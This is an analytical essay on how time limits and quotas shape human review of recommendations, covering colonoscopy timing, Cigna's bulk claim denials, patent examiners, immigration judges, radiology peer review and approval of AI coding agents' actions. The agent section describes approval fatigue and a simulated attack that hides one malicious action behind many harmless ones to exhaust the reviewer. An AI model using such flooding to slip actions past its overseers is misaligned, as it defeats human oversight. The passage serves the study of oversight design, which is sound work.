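Forcing functions that require more than waiting can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If those people are also the most likely to rubber-stamp, a forced delay will often apply to the reviewers least inclined to use the time to think.

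An alternative is to release the AI's help once someone has done some work. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares a generative AI tool that unlocks after observable engagement with the task with one that unlocks after a comparable wait, regardless of what the user does. The 7-minute policy left open whether any benefit comes from the delay or from what people do during it, and this comparison addresses that question. The paper also cites research suggesting that the best timing depends on the deadline. Early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time, but could harm it when they had enough time.

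If typing a reason unlocks the button, a hurried reviewer can satisfy the engagement rule by pasting in the same reason every time.

### Idle time and false records

In the 7-minute study, doctors spent more time without finding more polyps, but this doesn't prove that anyone idled. They may have spent the extra minute inspecting the bowel and found nothing more because there was little left to find, or because they looked again at parts they had already seen. Proving that they idled would require video of the examinations or another record of how they used the time.

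Time records can also be wrong without anyone cheating. *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement* (Kafetzis, Sodmann and colleagues, 2025) compared withdrawal times reported by doctors at a German university hospital with frame-by-frame analysis of 126 videos. The AI only measured time and did not advise the doctors. The doctors' reports were off by 4.2 minutes on average. When the true time was under 6 minutes, they overestimated it in 88 percent of cases, and their average error was 2.5 minutes. With an error of that size, a 4-minute withdrawal would be recorded as 6.5 minutes.

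This may be the result of doctors rounding up to meet the standard, but there are also innocent explanations. The doctors estimated their times as usual, with a wall clock in view, and had to subtract the minutes they spent removing polyps, where they made their largest errors. Rough estimates also tend to be too high for the shortest examinations. In Basel, where the doctors knew that a nurse was timing them, their median estimate was 7 minutes and the true median was 7.3. Doctors can evidently make accurate estimates when someone else is timing them, though the Basel doctors may simply have been paying more attention to the time.

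The proven cases of falsification come from other kinds of work, which also did not involve AI recommendations. In 2021, two guards at a federal jail in New York admitted falsifying records from the night in August 2019 when the financier Jeffrey Epstein died there. Staff were supposed to make a round of the unit every 30 minutes, but the guards had signed for rounds and prisoner counts they had not done. Prosecutors said that nobody had checked the unit for about eight hours. In 2024, the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working.

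These cases show that people sometimes fake the record when a log is the main evidence of their attention. Neither involved a minimum review time. The jail's rule set how often guards had to look, and the bank's employees allegedly faked activity in general. It is reasonable to infer that reviewers would do the same to satisfy a two-minute timer, but that is still a prediction.

Colonoscopy researchers are now trying to measure more directly how long the doctor spends looking at the bowel. *Development of a convolutional neural network-based AI-assisted multi-task colonoscopy withdrawal quality control* (2025) explains that ordinary withdrawal time includes stretches when the picture is blurred or the camera is pressed against the bowel wall. An AI system can leave these out, and *Colorectal mucosal exposure area assessment using artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the resulting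 "effective withdrawal time" is more closely related to adenoma detection. Review software could similarly stop the clock when the file isn't in the active window. This would keep reviewers from accumulating time on files open in other windows, but it would still count time when the file is active and the reviewer isn't paying attention.

Even a perfect measure of looking time would not distinguish skilled people from unskilled ones. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) notes that the best endoscopists find many adenomas in a short time, while weak ones may need 11 to 14 minutes. Rex therefore does not list time among the ways to improve detection. Rex thinks hospitals should still record it, but should look first at how many adenomas a doctor finds. If a doctor finds few and withdraws quickly, the remedy is to teach better technique, which will make the withdrawal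 longer anyway.

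## Throughput targets and the cost of disagreeing

A throughput target can limit how often reviewers override recommendations, even when no rule restricts overrides. Disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing, because a reviewer who accepts a recommendation may only have to click, while one who rejects it has to work out the right answer, record it and often explain it. A reviewer who must clear a fixed number of cases therefore has time for only a limited number of disagreements.

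Suppose that agreeing takes *a* minutes, overriding takes *b* minutes, and the reviewer has to clear *n* cases in *T* minutes. Agreeing with everything would take n × a minutes, and each override adds another b − a. The number of overrides can therefore be at most

(T − n × a) / (b − a)

The table applies this to a seven-hour day (*T* = 420) in which agreeing takes 4 minutes and overriding takes 20. The last column assumes 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong.

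| Cases required | Minutes left if the reviewer agrees with everything | Most overrides possible | Wrong recommendations, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 | 11 | 3 |
| 90 | 60 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 5 |

With 60 cases, the reviewer has time to correct every mistake. With 100, even someone who spots all five mistakes can correct only one.

A quota can also make other targets impossible to meet honestly. An override band of 5 to 15 percent would require at least 5 overrides in 90 cases, but the reviewer has time for only 3. With a minimum review time of 5 minutes, the same 90 cases would take at least seven and a half hours. A reviewer could still meet all three targets by making trivial edits, which take far less than 20 minutes, and by keeping several cases open at once so that their recorded review times overlap.

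A reviewer can also make time for overrides by reading less. If they spend 2 minutes instead of 4 on each case they accept, they have time for 12 overrides in 100 cases. But someone who reads for half as long will probably notice fewer mistakes, so the extra time may go unused.

Employers often make disagreement slower by requiring written reasons only for overrides. The ICO's audit toolkit recommends logging such reasons, and Virginia's pretrial officers have to write them. If the writing takes 10 of the 20 minutes, dropping the requirement would let the reviewer with 90 cases override 10 of them instead of 3. The reasons are still worth having, because a colleague can check them and a developer can learn from them, but reviewers can avoid writing them by agreeing.

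Asking for a two-minute note on every decision would reduce that temptation. Agreeing would then take 6 minutes and overriding 12, so each override would take 6 extra minutes instead of 16. The employer would have to accept fewer cases, since no reviewer could clear more than 70 in a day.

Time pressure favours the quicker decision, which may not suit the employer or the person affected, depending on the workplace.

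### Bulk denials at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna made it very quick for reviewers to agree with its software on one group of claims. Its PxDx process, short for "procedure to diagnosis", applies to tests and treatments that patients have already had. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who can confirm the denial.

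PxDx does simple code matching. In a public reply to its critics, Cigna said PxDx doesn't involve algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and Cigna (2025) again rejected the word "algorithm" in its answer to a lawsuit. The doctor's position is the same whatever anyone calls PxDx, because the software has already sorted the claims and proposed an answer.

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had used a review process to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Another handled more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna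 doctor said 50 claims took about 10 seconds.

Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna (2023) described PxDx in a press release as a way to pay doctors faster for common procedures. In a longer reply, it said that PxDx covers about 50 procedures, including vitamin D tests and chemical peels, and that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said that medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

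*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's) reports that Cigna described this as an individual review, with no more than 50 claims sent to a doctor at a time. If the average in the internal records is right, a doctor finished a batch of 50 in one minute.

The relevant override rate is the share of unmatched claims that a doctor decided to pay. ProPublica couldn't establish this rate, and Cigna's reply doesn't give it. The 94 percent figure doesn't show how often doctors disagreed with the software, because no doctor handles the claims it counts.

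Cigna's best argument is that a doctor doesn't need long to confirm that a claim falls outside a sound rule. Speed does more harm when the rule doesn't fit the patient. ProPublica describes a man whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary.

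Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so 95 percent of denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Cigna's Medicare Advantage members appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80 percent of those appeals, according to figures that ProPublica quotes from the chair of a congressional committee. Those requests were more expensive, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate is a poor guide to PxDx denials in general.

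Cigna's planning shows how much the cost of a denial matters. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so those denials would have lost money with conventional reviews. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

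The records don't show that medical directors had to clear a set number of PxDx claims. The directors received monthly scorecards of how fast they cleared these claims, but their speed came mainly from the design of the process. The case is therefore better evidence of how little review a signature can involve than of how people respond to a target.

### A productivity score for doctors

Cigna's medical directors also decide more complicated requests one at a time, such as those for advance approval of surgery or an expensive drug. Debby Day did this work, which involved no AI, from 2005 to 2022. Nurses could approve requests themselves, so they sent the doctors the cases they wanted to deny or weren't sure about. When Day agreed with a nurse's recommendation, she was therefore usually confirming a proposed denial.

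Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, examined the monthly dashboards on which more than 70 doctors could compare their output. Each type of case had a "handle time", which was four minutes for an advance approval and four and a half for a hospital discharge. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as the maximum they should take.

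The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage. Cigna wouldn't explain the calculation, but the reporters tried this formula:

score = (cases handled × handle time for each) / time worked

It reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within about two percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate but didn't explain how.

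In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required her to raise her score to at least 70 percent or risk dismissal. Under the formula, a doctor who handled only advance approvals would have to average no more than 5.7 minutes per case to reach that score. If confirming a nurse's denial took 4 minutes and overturning it took 20, the doctor could overturn about one in nine denials and still meet the target. To score 100 percent, the doctor couldn't overturn any without saving time on other cases.

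Whether this pushed doctors towards denial depends on which decision was quicker. Cigna told the reporters approving everything would be far quicker, because a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and possibly a phone call to the patient's doctor. Day and another former medical director said denying was quicker, because the nurse had already written the justification and a doctor could paste it in. They said colleagues called this "click and close". Cigna said it didn't know the term and wouldn't tolerate the practice.

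Both accounts could be true of different cases. A denial written from scratch probably takes a doctor longer than an approval. But these cases arrived with the denial already drafted, and a doctor who wanted to approve one responsibly had to check whether the nurse was wrong. Day described errors she found when she checked. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck as unnecessary, when the injury was to the hip. Another file listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby.

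There is good evidence that the score was a target. In a 2019 email, Day's manager listed transaction volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards. In a recorded call, when Day asked about quality, a supervisor turned to her need to raise productivity. Cigna said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and not to evaluate doctors, but later said managers might discuss the score with someone who was far out of line with similar colleagues. It denied tying pay to denials or handle times, called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it was reassessing the dashboard because it had caused confusion.

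There is less evidence that the target made decisions worse. It consists of former doctors' accounts and Day's examples, with no comparison of the same doctors' decisions before and after the pressure increased. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, which could have provided an independent check, but she said nobody would tell her. The evidence about naviHealth's case managers is similar, in that the documents establish a target more firmly than its effect on patients.

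A target based on average times could also tighten without anyone deciding that it should. If a company recalculates the average each year and some doctors start clicking through their cases, the average falls and careful doctors get less time. That is a prediction, since Cigna didn't say how often it updated its handle times. By contrast, Rucker and Armstrong report that in 2022 the pharmacy chain Walgreens dropped measures of pharmacists' speed from performance reviews, after complaints that they could lead to dangerous mistakes.

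### What courts and regulators require of a signature

Six patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors had done so by signing the PxDx denials. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

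The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge dismissed the patients' claims for the benefits themselves, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, and found that three of the six had not had their bills reviewed through PxDx. The judge let two claims proceed, one that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plans and another under California's unfair competition law.

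Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, the two sides proposed to file their arguments about whether the suit can proceed as a class action between 29 October 2026 and 15 March 2027. The schedule then in place set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

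The House Committee on Energy and Commerce requested documents from Cigna in May 2023, and the Department of Labor was still looking into such practices a year later.

State legislatures have concentrated on who makes the decision. California already required a licensed, competent clinician to decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and since January 2025 it has also barred software from making that decision. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem Day described. A medical director must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, which would include a nurse's. But neither law sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, so a doctor with four minutes per case could comply on paper while confirming nearly every proposed denial.

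Regulators also have good reasons to want speed. In Maine, an insurer must answer an ordinary request for advance approval within 72 hours or two business days, whichever is shorter. Mayette, Rampulla and Whalen (2026), in *Examination Report of Cigna Health & Life Insurance Company*, checked 299 such requests from 2023, none related to PxDx, and found that Cigna had completed 61 of them late. Cigna blamed a staff shortage. Maine treats a request as granted if the insurer misses the deadline, yet Cigna had denied 34 of the 61. The rule protects patients when insurers are late, but it also gives managers a reason to hurry their reviewers.

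### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

The best evidence that time limits change decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent. Much like a person reviewing AI recommendations, an examiner can let someone else's claim stand or do the work to challenge it, though the research didn't involve AI recommendations.

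Granting a patent is usually quicker than rejecting the application. The law requires the examiner to show why an application fails, which means searching for earlier inventions and writing an explanation. A rejection often doesn't end the matter, because the applicant can amend the application and try again.

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied the effect of review time in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). Examiners get an average of about 19 hours per application, but the allowance varies with the technology and the examiner's grade. Each promotion cuts it by roughly 10 to 15 percent, because the office expects senior staff to work faster. At the highest grade in the study, examiners have about half as much time as at the lowest for the same kind of application. The office also judges examiners by how much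 they complete.

Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions. After each promotion, examiners granted a larger share of applications and contributed fewer of the references to earlier inventions. They also rejected fewer applications for obviousness, which takes a lot of time because the examiner has to argue that a skilled person could have combined existing ideas. Their estimates imply that the office's grant rate would fall by nearly a fifth if every examiner had as much time as the most junior ones.

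A higher grant rate could be an improvement if junior examiners reject too many good applications. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan. The extra patents that American examiners granted after promotion were less likely than average to win approval there. Foreign offices apply somewhat different law, but their decisions provide an independent check.

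Examiners also gain experience as they are promoted, which might make them more lenient, and the most senior can approve applications without a supervisor's signature. But experience accumulates gradually, whereas the grant rate jumped when the time allowance fell and then levelled off. The pattern also held for promotions that brought no new signing authority. Each examiner is compared with their own record at other grades, so the result can't simply reflect lenient people getting promoted.

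Unlike the accounts from Cigna, the study therefore supports a causal claim. Giving reviewers less time per case leads them to make more of the decisions that take less work, and the additional decisions are worse on average. The study doesn't show that anyone cheated. Frakes and Wasserman's examiners didn't have time for everything, so they did less searching.

Quotas also affect when people do the work. *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* (2020), by the same researchers, found that examiners completed nearly half of their first substantive reports just before a deadline. An office's average hours per application can therefore hide a rush at the end of each period.

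### 700 cases a year for immigration judges

Immigration judges decide whether the US government may deport someone. They work for the Justice Department rather than the independent judiciary, so the department can set their performance standards. In March 2018 it announced that, from October, a judge would have to complete at least 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15 percent of decisions sent back by higher tribunals to be rated satisfactory. It also set targets for speed, including finishing 95 percent of full hearings on the first scheduled date. These judges were not reviewing AI recommendations.

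A judge who works 220 seven-hour days has an average of 2.2 hours for each of 700 cases, including preparation, hearings and paperwork. If someone doesn't turn up, the judge can order deportation in their absence within minutes, and the case counts as complete. A contested asylum claim with witnesses can take most of a day. Postponing a hearing so that someone can find a lawyer does not add to the judge's total of completed cases.

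The limit on returned decisions was meant to protect quality, and it rested on a result that the judge didn't control. But it covered only appealed cases, so it was weakest for the people least able to appeal. A mistaken deportation order doesn't affect the judge's figure if the person has no lawyer and accepts it, whereas government lawyers can appeal when a judge wrongly lets someone stay.

The department suspended the standards in October 2021, after three years of opposition from the judges' union. Officials who decide cases outside immigration have also had production quotas, including those at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

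*How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging* (Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) compares hundreds of thousands of decisions from before and after the quota began. Judges ordered more deportations afterwards, both in people's absence and after full hearings. The increase was largest among judges who had previously been least inclined to order deportation.

That is what one would expect if time pressure favoured deportation orders, but the evidence is weaker than for patents. The quota applied to all the judges at once, so there was no comparison group. Around the same time, in 2018, the Attorney General narrowed asylum for victims of domestic violence and restricted judges' power to put cases on hold. Both changes would have most affected judges who used to let more people stay. The quota also came from an administration that openly wanted more deportations,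 so judges may have responded to what they thought their employer wanted as well as to time pressure. The study is good evidence that decisions changed with the policy as a whole, but it is harder to say how much of the change was caused by the 700-case quota.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

For people who use AI agents, refusing also takes more work than approving, though they usually have no formal quota. A coding agent may stop and ask permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Approving takes a keystroke, but to refuse, the person has to understand what is wrong, explain what the agent should do instead and wait for another attempt.

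Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of the agent's permission requests, an override rate of about 7 percent. Anthropic was worried that some of this agreement reflected approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users stop answering approval requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some people may be replacing many small approvals with general supervision, which could be a better use of their attention. The figures can't establish that experienced users interrupt at the right moments, and people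 who keep using an agent may differ from those who quit early.

Reviewers at work are less free to switch the requests off. The loan-servicing reviewer in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* handles 300 proposals a day, which leaves an average of 84 seconds for each in a seven-hour day. If approving takes one minute and properly investigating a proposal to freeze an account takes 20, the reviewer has time to investigate six and approve the rest. An employer who rewards people for the number of agent tasks they complete would turn this workload into a throughput target, though the effects of such a reward are still only predicted.

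Fatigue could make the limit tighter than the clock does. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then gets worse. Reliability after *ℓ* requests is

r(ℓ) = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)

until it reaches a minimum of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of those around the fiftieth and only a fifth from the sixty-fifth onwards.

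Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with an AI guard that scores the risk of each proposed action and decides which to send for approval. The test used 125 coding actions chosen to be difficult. Dangerous actions went through unseen when the guard sent too few, and the reviewer got tired when it sent too many.

| Simulated reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the best setting | Dangerous actions that got through at the best setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard sent everything |
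|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewers in this experiment were simulated. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tired in this way. Real reviewers might tire more slowly, recover after a break or make mistakes from the beginning. One author judged which of the 125 actions were dangerous, and when Turan had an AI model label them in three different roles, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

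In another simulation, an attacker exploited this limit by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review used up the reviewer's attention before the malicious one arrived, and the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time. With a guard that sent 26 percent, the reviewer was still fresh and caught it. That guard began to fail only when the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

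Sending fewer requests for review is safe only if the guard can identify the ones that need it. It couldn't do this reliably on Turan's difficult actions, and to catch every dangerous one it had to send practically all the safe ones too.

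## Sampling quotas and second checks

An organisation that can't review every case carefully can still have a second reviewer decide a few of them again and compare the two decisions. A sampling quota sets how many of these second checks reviewers do, but not which cases they choose or how they judge them.

### What a sample can establish

A sample is informative if someone draws the cases at random, so that every decision has the same chance of a second check, and if the checker judges them independently, ideally without seeing the first answer. The share of mistakes in the sample is then a fair estimate of the share in all the reviewer's decisions. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and the organisation checks *n* of them, the estimate will typically be off by about

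√(p × (1 − p) / n)

When 4 percent of decisions are wrong, the standard error of the estimated error rate is about 2 percentage points with 100 random checks and 1 point with 400. The size of the caseload hardly matters, so a percentage is an odd way to set a quota. Ten percent of 50,000 decisions is 5,000 checks, far more than a manager needs to estimate the error rate. Ten percent of 200 decisions is only 20 checks, and if 8 of the 200 decisions are wrong, the sample has a better than two in five chance of containing none of them.

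Even a good sample of second checks measures how often two reviewers disagree, not how often the first is wrong. Both can make the same mistake, and when they disagree, the second may be wrong. Random selection also doesn't make the checker independent. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, selects decisions at random but checks them itself.

### How easy cases lower the error rate

Suppose a reviewer has made 1,000 decisions, of which 800 were simple and 200 were difficult. The reviewer got 1 percent of the simple ones and 16 percent of the difficult ones wrong, which makes 40 mistakes, or 4 percent overall. A colleague has to check 100 of the decisions, and needs 3 minutes for a simple one and 15 for a difficult one. The last column shows what happens if the colleague also lets half of the mistakes pass.

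| Cases the colleague checks | Time needed | Error rate if the colleague records every mistake | Error rate if the colleague records half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (80 simple, 20 difficult) | 9 hours | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 95 simple, 5 difficult | 6 hours | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 100 simple | 5 hours | 1.0% | 0.5% |

All three samples meet the quota. By choosing only simple cases, the colleague saves four hours and cuts the reported error rate to a quarter of the true one, without recording anything false. The reported rate also no longer reflects errors on difficult cases. If the reviewer began getting 32 percent of those wrong, the true rate would rise to 7.2 percent, but a sample of simple cases would still show 1 percent.

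The colleague who does the second check also has reasons to be lenient. Disagreeing takes longer than agreeing, it may lead to an awkward conversation, and the reviewer may be checking the colleague's work next month.

A quota with a deadline also encourages people to leave the checks until the end. Someone who must do 60 checks a quarter could do about one each working day, or 30 on each of the last two days, with little time to think about each one. If they then pick recent cases, the sample will also miss most of the quarter. Patent examiners rush before deadlines, which makes this delay plausible, though they were doing their main work rather than second checks.

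Long review periods delay feedback even if nobody procrastinates. *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital network in Philadelphia whose radiologists used to check one another's work in six-month periods. A committee looked at the serious disagreements only when a period ended, and the original radiologist heard about a disagreement only if the committee upheld it. A radiologist could therefore repeat a mistake for months after a colleague had spotted it.

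### Radiologists who score their colleagues

Many radiology practices set quotas for second checks, and researchers have compared these checks with other ways of finding errors. The evidence below covers people checking other people's readings of scans, and none of it involves AI recommendations. The main American system is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology has run since 2003. By January 2019, 1,036 practices with about 18,000 clinicians were using it, according to the trade news site Radiology Business.

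A check begins when a radiologist reads a patient's new scan and compares it with an earlier one. If the radiologist forms an opinion of the earlier report and scores it, that counts as a peer review, according to the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* page. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes the scale. A score of 1 means the radiologist agrees with the report. A 2 means the report missed a diagnosis radiologists wouldn't usually be expected to make, a 3 means it missed one they should usually make, and a 4 means it missed one they should almost always make. A score of 0, added later, is for praise.

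Practices differ in their quotas and in who picks the cases. Diagnostic Imaging describes radiologists in Pennsylvania who choose the cases themselves. MUSC's university hospital assigns 10 random cases a week, according to *Quality Assurance Through Peervue for Faculty & Residents*. O'Keeffe and colleagues studied a practice in Edmonton, Canada, that set targets of 4 to 10 a day.

RADPEER users are supposed to score every earlier scan they consult, but O'Keeffe and colleagues say they often skip the check when they are busy, and probably skip the most complex cases. Other researchers make a similar point about CT and MRI scans, which take longer to check. This is the pattern in the worked example, though the evidence is experts' judgement rather than a count of the cases radiologists skipped.

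The Edmonton practice had software pick the cases at random, but the cases that were checked weren't necessarily a random sample. The ten radiologists checked 76 percent of the 2,241 cases the software assigned. One checked all 254 of theirs, and another checked 75 of 288. Taking part was voluntary, and some cases couldn't be checked because the old images or reports were missing, so the gaps aren't evidence of gaming. They could still distort the measured disagreement rate. The radiologists disagreed with the earlier report in 12 of the 1,705 cases they checked, or 0.7 percent. If they would have disagreed with 5 percent of the unchecked reports, the rate across all assigned cases would be about 1.7 percent.

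The practice then made participation mandatory. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* later reported that radiologists completed 93 percent of 31,293 assigned checks and that the disagreement rate was again 0.7 percent. More complete sampling evidently did not uncover many missed disagreements. Either there were few to find, or the radiologists were not finding or recording them.

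### Scored reviews compared with blinded rereading

The studies that O'Keeffe and colleagues collected, most of which examined RADPEER-style scoring, report some disagreement in 2.9 to 4.4 percent of cases. Studies in which radiologists reread scans without seeing the first report often find far more. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes one such study from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans. They had major disagreements with other people's reports in 26 percent of cases, and with their own earlier reports in 32 percent.

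Many scans allow more than one reasonable reading, so a radiologist who disagrees with their own earlier report a third of the time is not necessarily correcting a mistake. O'Keeffe and colleagues add that research studies contain more abnormal scans than ordinary practice does, and that readers in those studies record more kinds of finding. People have less to disagree about when most scans are normal. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that scored review misses nine tenths of all errors.

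A fairer comparison uses routine cases. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (Merritt and Baram-Clothier, 2013) reports on outside panels of academic radiologists who reviewed more than 12,600 readings by 42 radiologists, with 200 to 300 random cases from each. The panels found significant errors in 3.5 percent of cases, which Merritt and Baram-Clothier say is up to ten times the rate that practices report from their own RADPEER reviews. Their summary doesn't mention blinding, and the foundation that ran the reviews has an interest in showing that outside review works better. But the 3.5 percent rate is close to the everyday error rate of 3 to 5 percent that Brady cites.

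| Who checked, and which cases | Any disagreement | Serious disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues, in earlier studies of scored review | 2.9–4.4% | 0.2–3.0% |
| Colleagues, random cases in Edmonton (pilot) | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Outside panels, random routine cases | Not comparable | 3.5% |
| Blinded rereading of 60 CT scans | Not comparable | 26% (others' reports), 32% (own reports) |

The Edmonton figures exclude CT and MRI, where disagreement is more common, so the choice of cases explains part of the difference between that practice and the others. But results from an American abdominal imaging department suggest that it can't explain all of the gap between reviews by colleagues and reviews by outsiders. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports that ten radiologists there did nearly 1,700 RADPEER-style reviews in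 a year. They recorded 44 minor disagreements and no significant or major ones. At the outside panels' rate of 3.5 percent, there would have been about 60. The department also collected mistakes that radiologists had come across in other ways, and a year of these submissions contained 94 significant errors and 36 major ones.

Those submissions show that the department made serious errors that a year of scored reviews had not recorded. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people sent in cases they already knew had gone wrong.

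Seeing the first report probably makes a checker more likely to agree with it. RADPEER users also see a newer scan, which should make them more likely to disagree, because it can reveal what the earlier reader missed. Brady cites a study of old mammograms from women later diagnosed with cancer. Radiologists saw signs of cancer on 41 percent of the images when they reread them blind, and on 75 percent when they knew about the diagnosis. RADPEER's low disagreement rates are more striking because its users have this kind of hindsight.

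There is direct evidence that radiologists score one another leniently. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which some of the comments radiologists wrote beside scores of 1 criticised the earlier report in ways that should have earned it a 2. Scores also depend on who gives them. In one institution, the share of 2s that each radiologist gave ranged from 0 to 7.3 percent, and when several specialists rescored 25 serious disagreements, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

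The American College of Radiology surveyed more than 300 practices about RADPEER. Radiology Business reports that 92 percent used it to meet accreditation requirements and 76 percent to improve safety and quality. Thirty-one percent said their practice underreported significant disagreements, and 44 percent said it didn't. The reasons given for underreporting included fear of offending colleagues, fear of retribution, cases that weren't chosen at random and reluctance to spend time writing up a disagreement. Thirty-five percent felt awkward evaluating senior colleagues.

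These answers support the predictions about leniency and, less directly, about case selection. They don't show how many radiologists deliberately chose easy cases to fill a quota. A radiologist who skips a complicated CT scan may only want to go home on time, but this still skews the sample toward easy cases.

### Peer learning without scores

Many radiology departments have responded by giving up scores. In *peer learning*, radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, and the department discusses them anonymously. In *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018) recommend replacing the scale with two labels. A "learning opportunity" is an apparent error or a problem with the system, and a "great call" is a correct finding that another radiologist might well have missed. In their experience, people at meetings about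 scored cases argued over the score and said little about how to prevent the error.

Donnelly and colleagues want departments to keep learning separate from the search for poor performers, because people who are being judged hide mistakes they would otherwise discuss. They also prefer to find instructive cases through sources that already reveal errors, such as complaints, discussions with other doctors and the results of surgery or tissue tests. Tissue tests provide an independent outcome because the radiologist can't influence what the pathologist sees.

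The number of reported cases rises sharply after a switch from scored review to peer learning. In the Philadelphia network, the last year of scored review produced 5 significant disagreements, and the first year of peer learning produced 416 submissions. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because 146 of the submissions were great calls and others were too minor to have counted under the old system. But the 187 errors of perception, where a radiologist overlooked something, still greatly outnumber the 5 disagreements. Lee and colleagues concluded that the old process had mostly documented compliance.

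*Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* reports similar results from another department. Submissions rose from 3 to 36 a month, participating radiologists from 5 to 35, and improvement projects from 5 to 61.

These studies compare a department before and after the change, with no control group, and a new programme backed by the department's leaders may attract enthusiasm whatever its design. They measure participation, projects and radiologists' opinions, which don't show that radiologists now miss fewer tumours, though projects that fix a recurring problem could well reduce the number missed.

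Peer learning can have quotas too. The Philadelphia radiologists had to submit at least two cases a month, and someone short of cases could easily praise a colleague's great call instead of reporting an error. It is unknown whether anyone did this. The quota doesn't seem to have been strictly enforced, since radiologists averaged fewer than 17 submissions in the year, well below the required 24. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that hospitals judge radiologists on participation, for example by the share of conferences they attend. A radiologist can meet that target by attending without contributing, but it gives nobody a reason to conceal a mistake.

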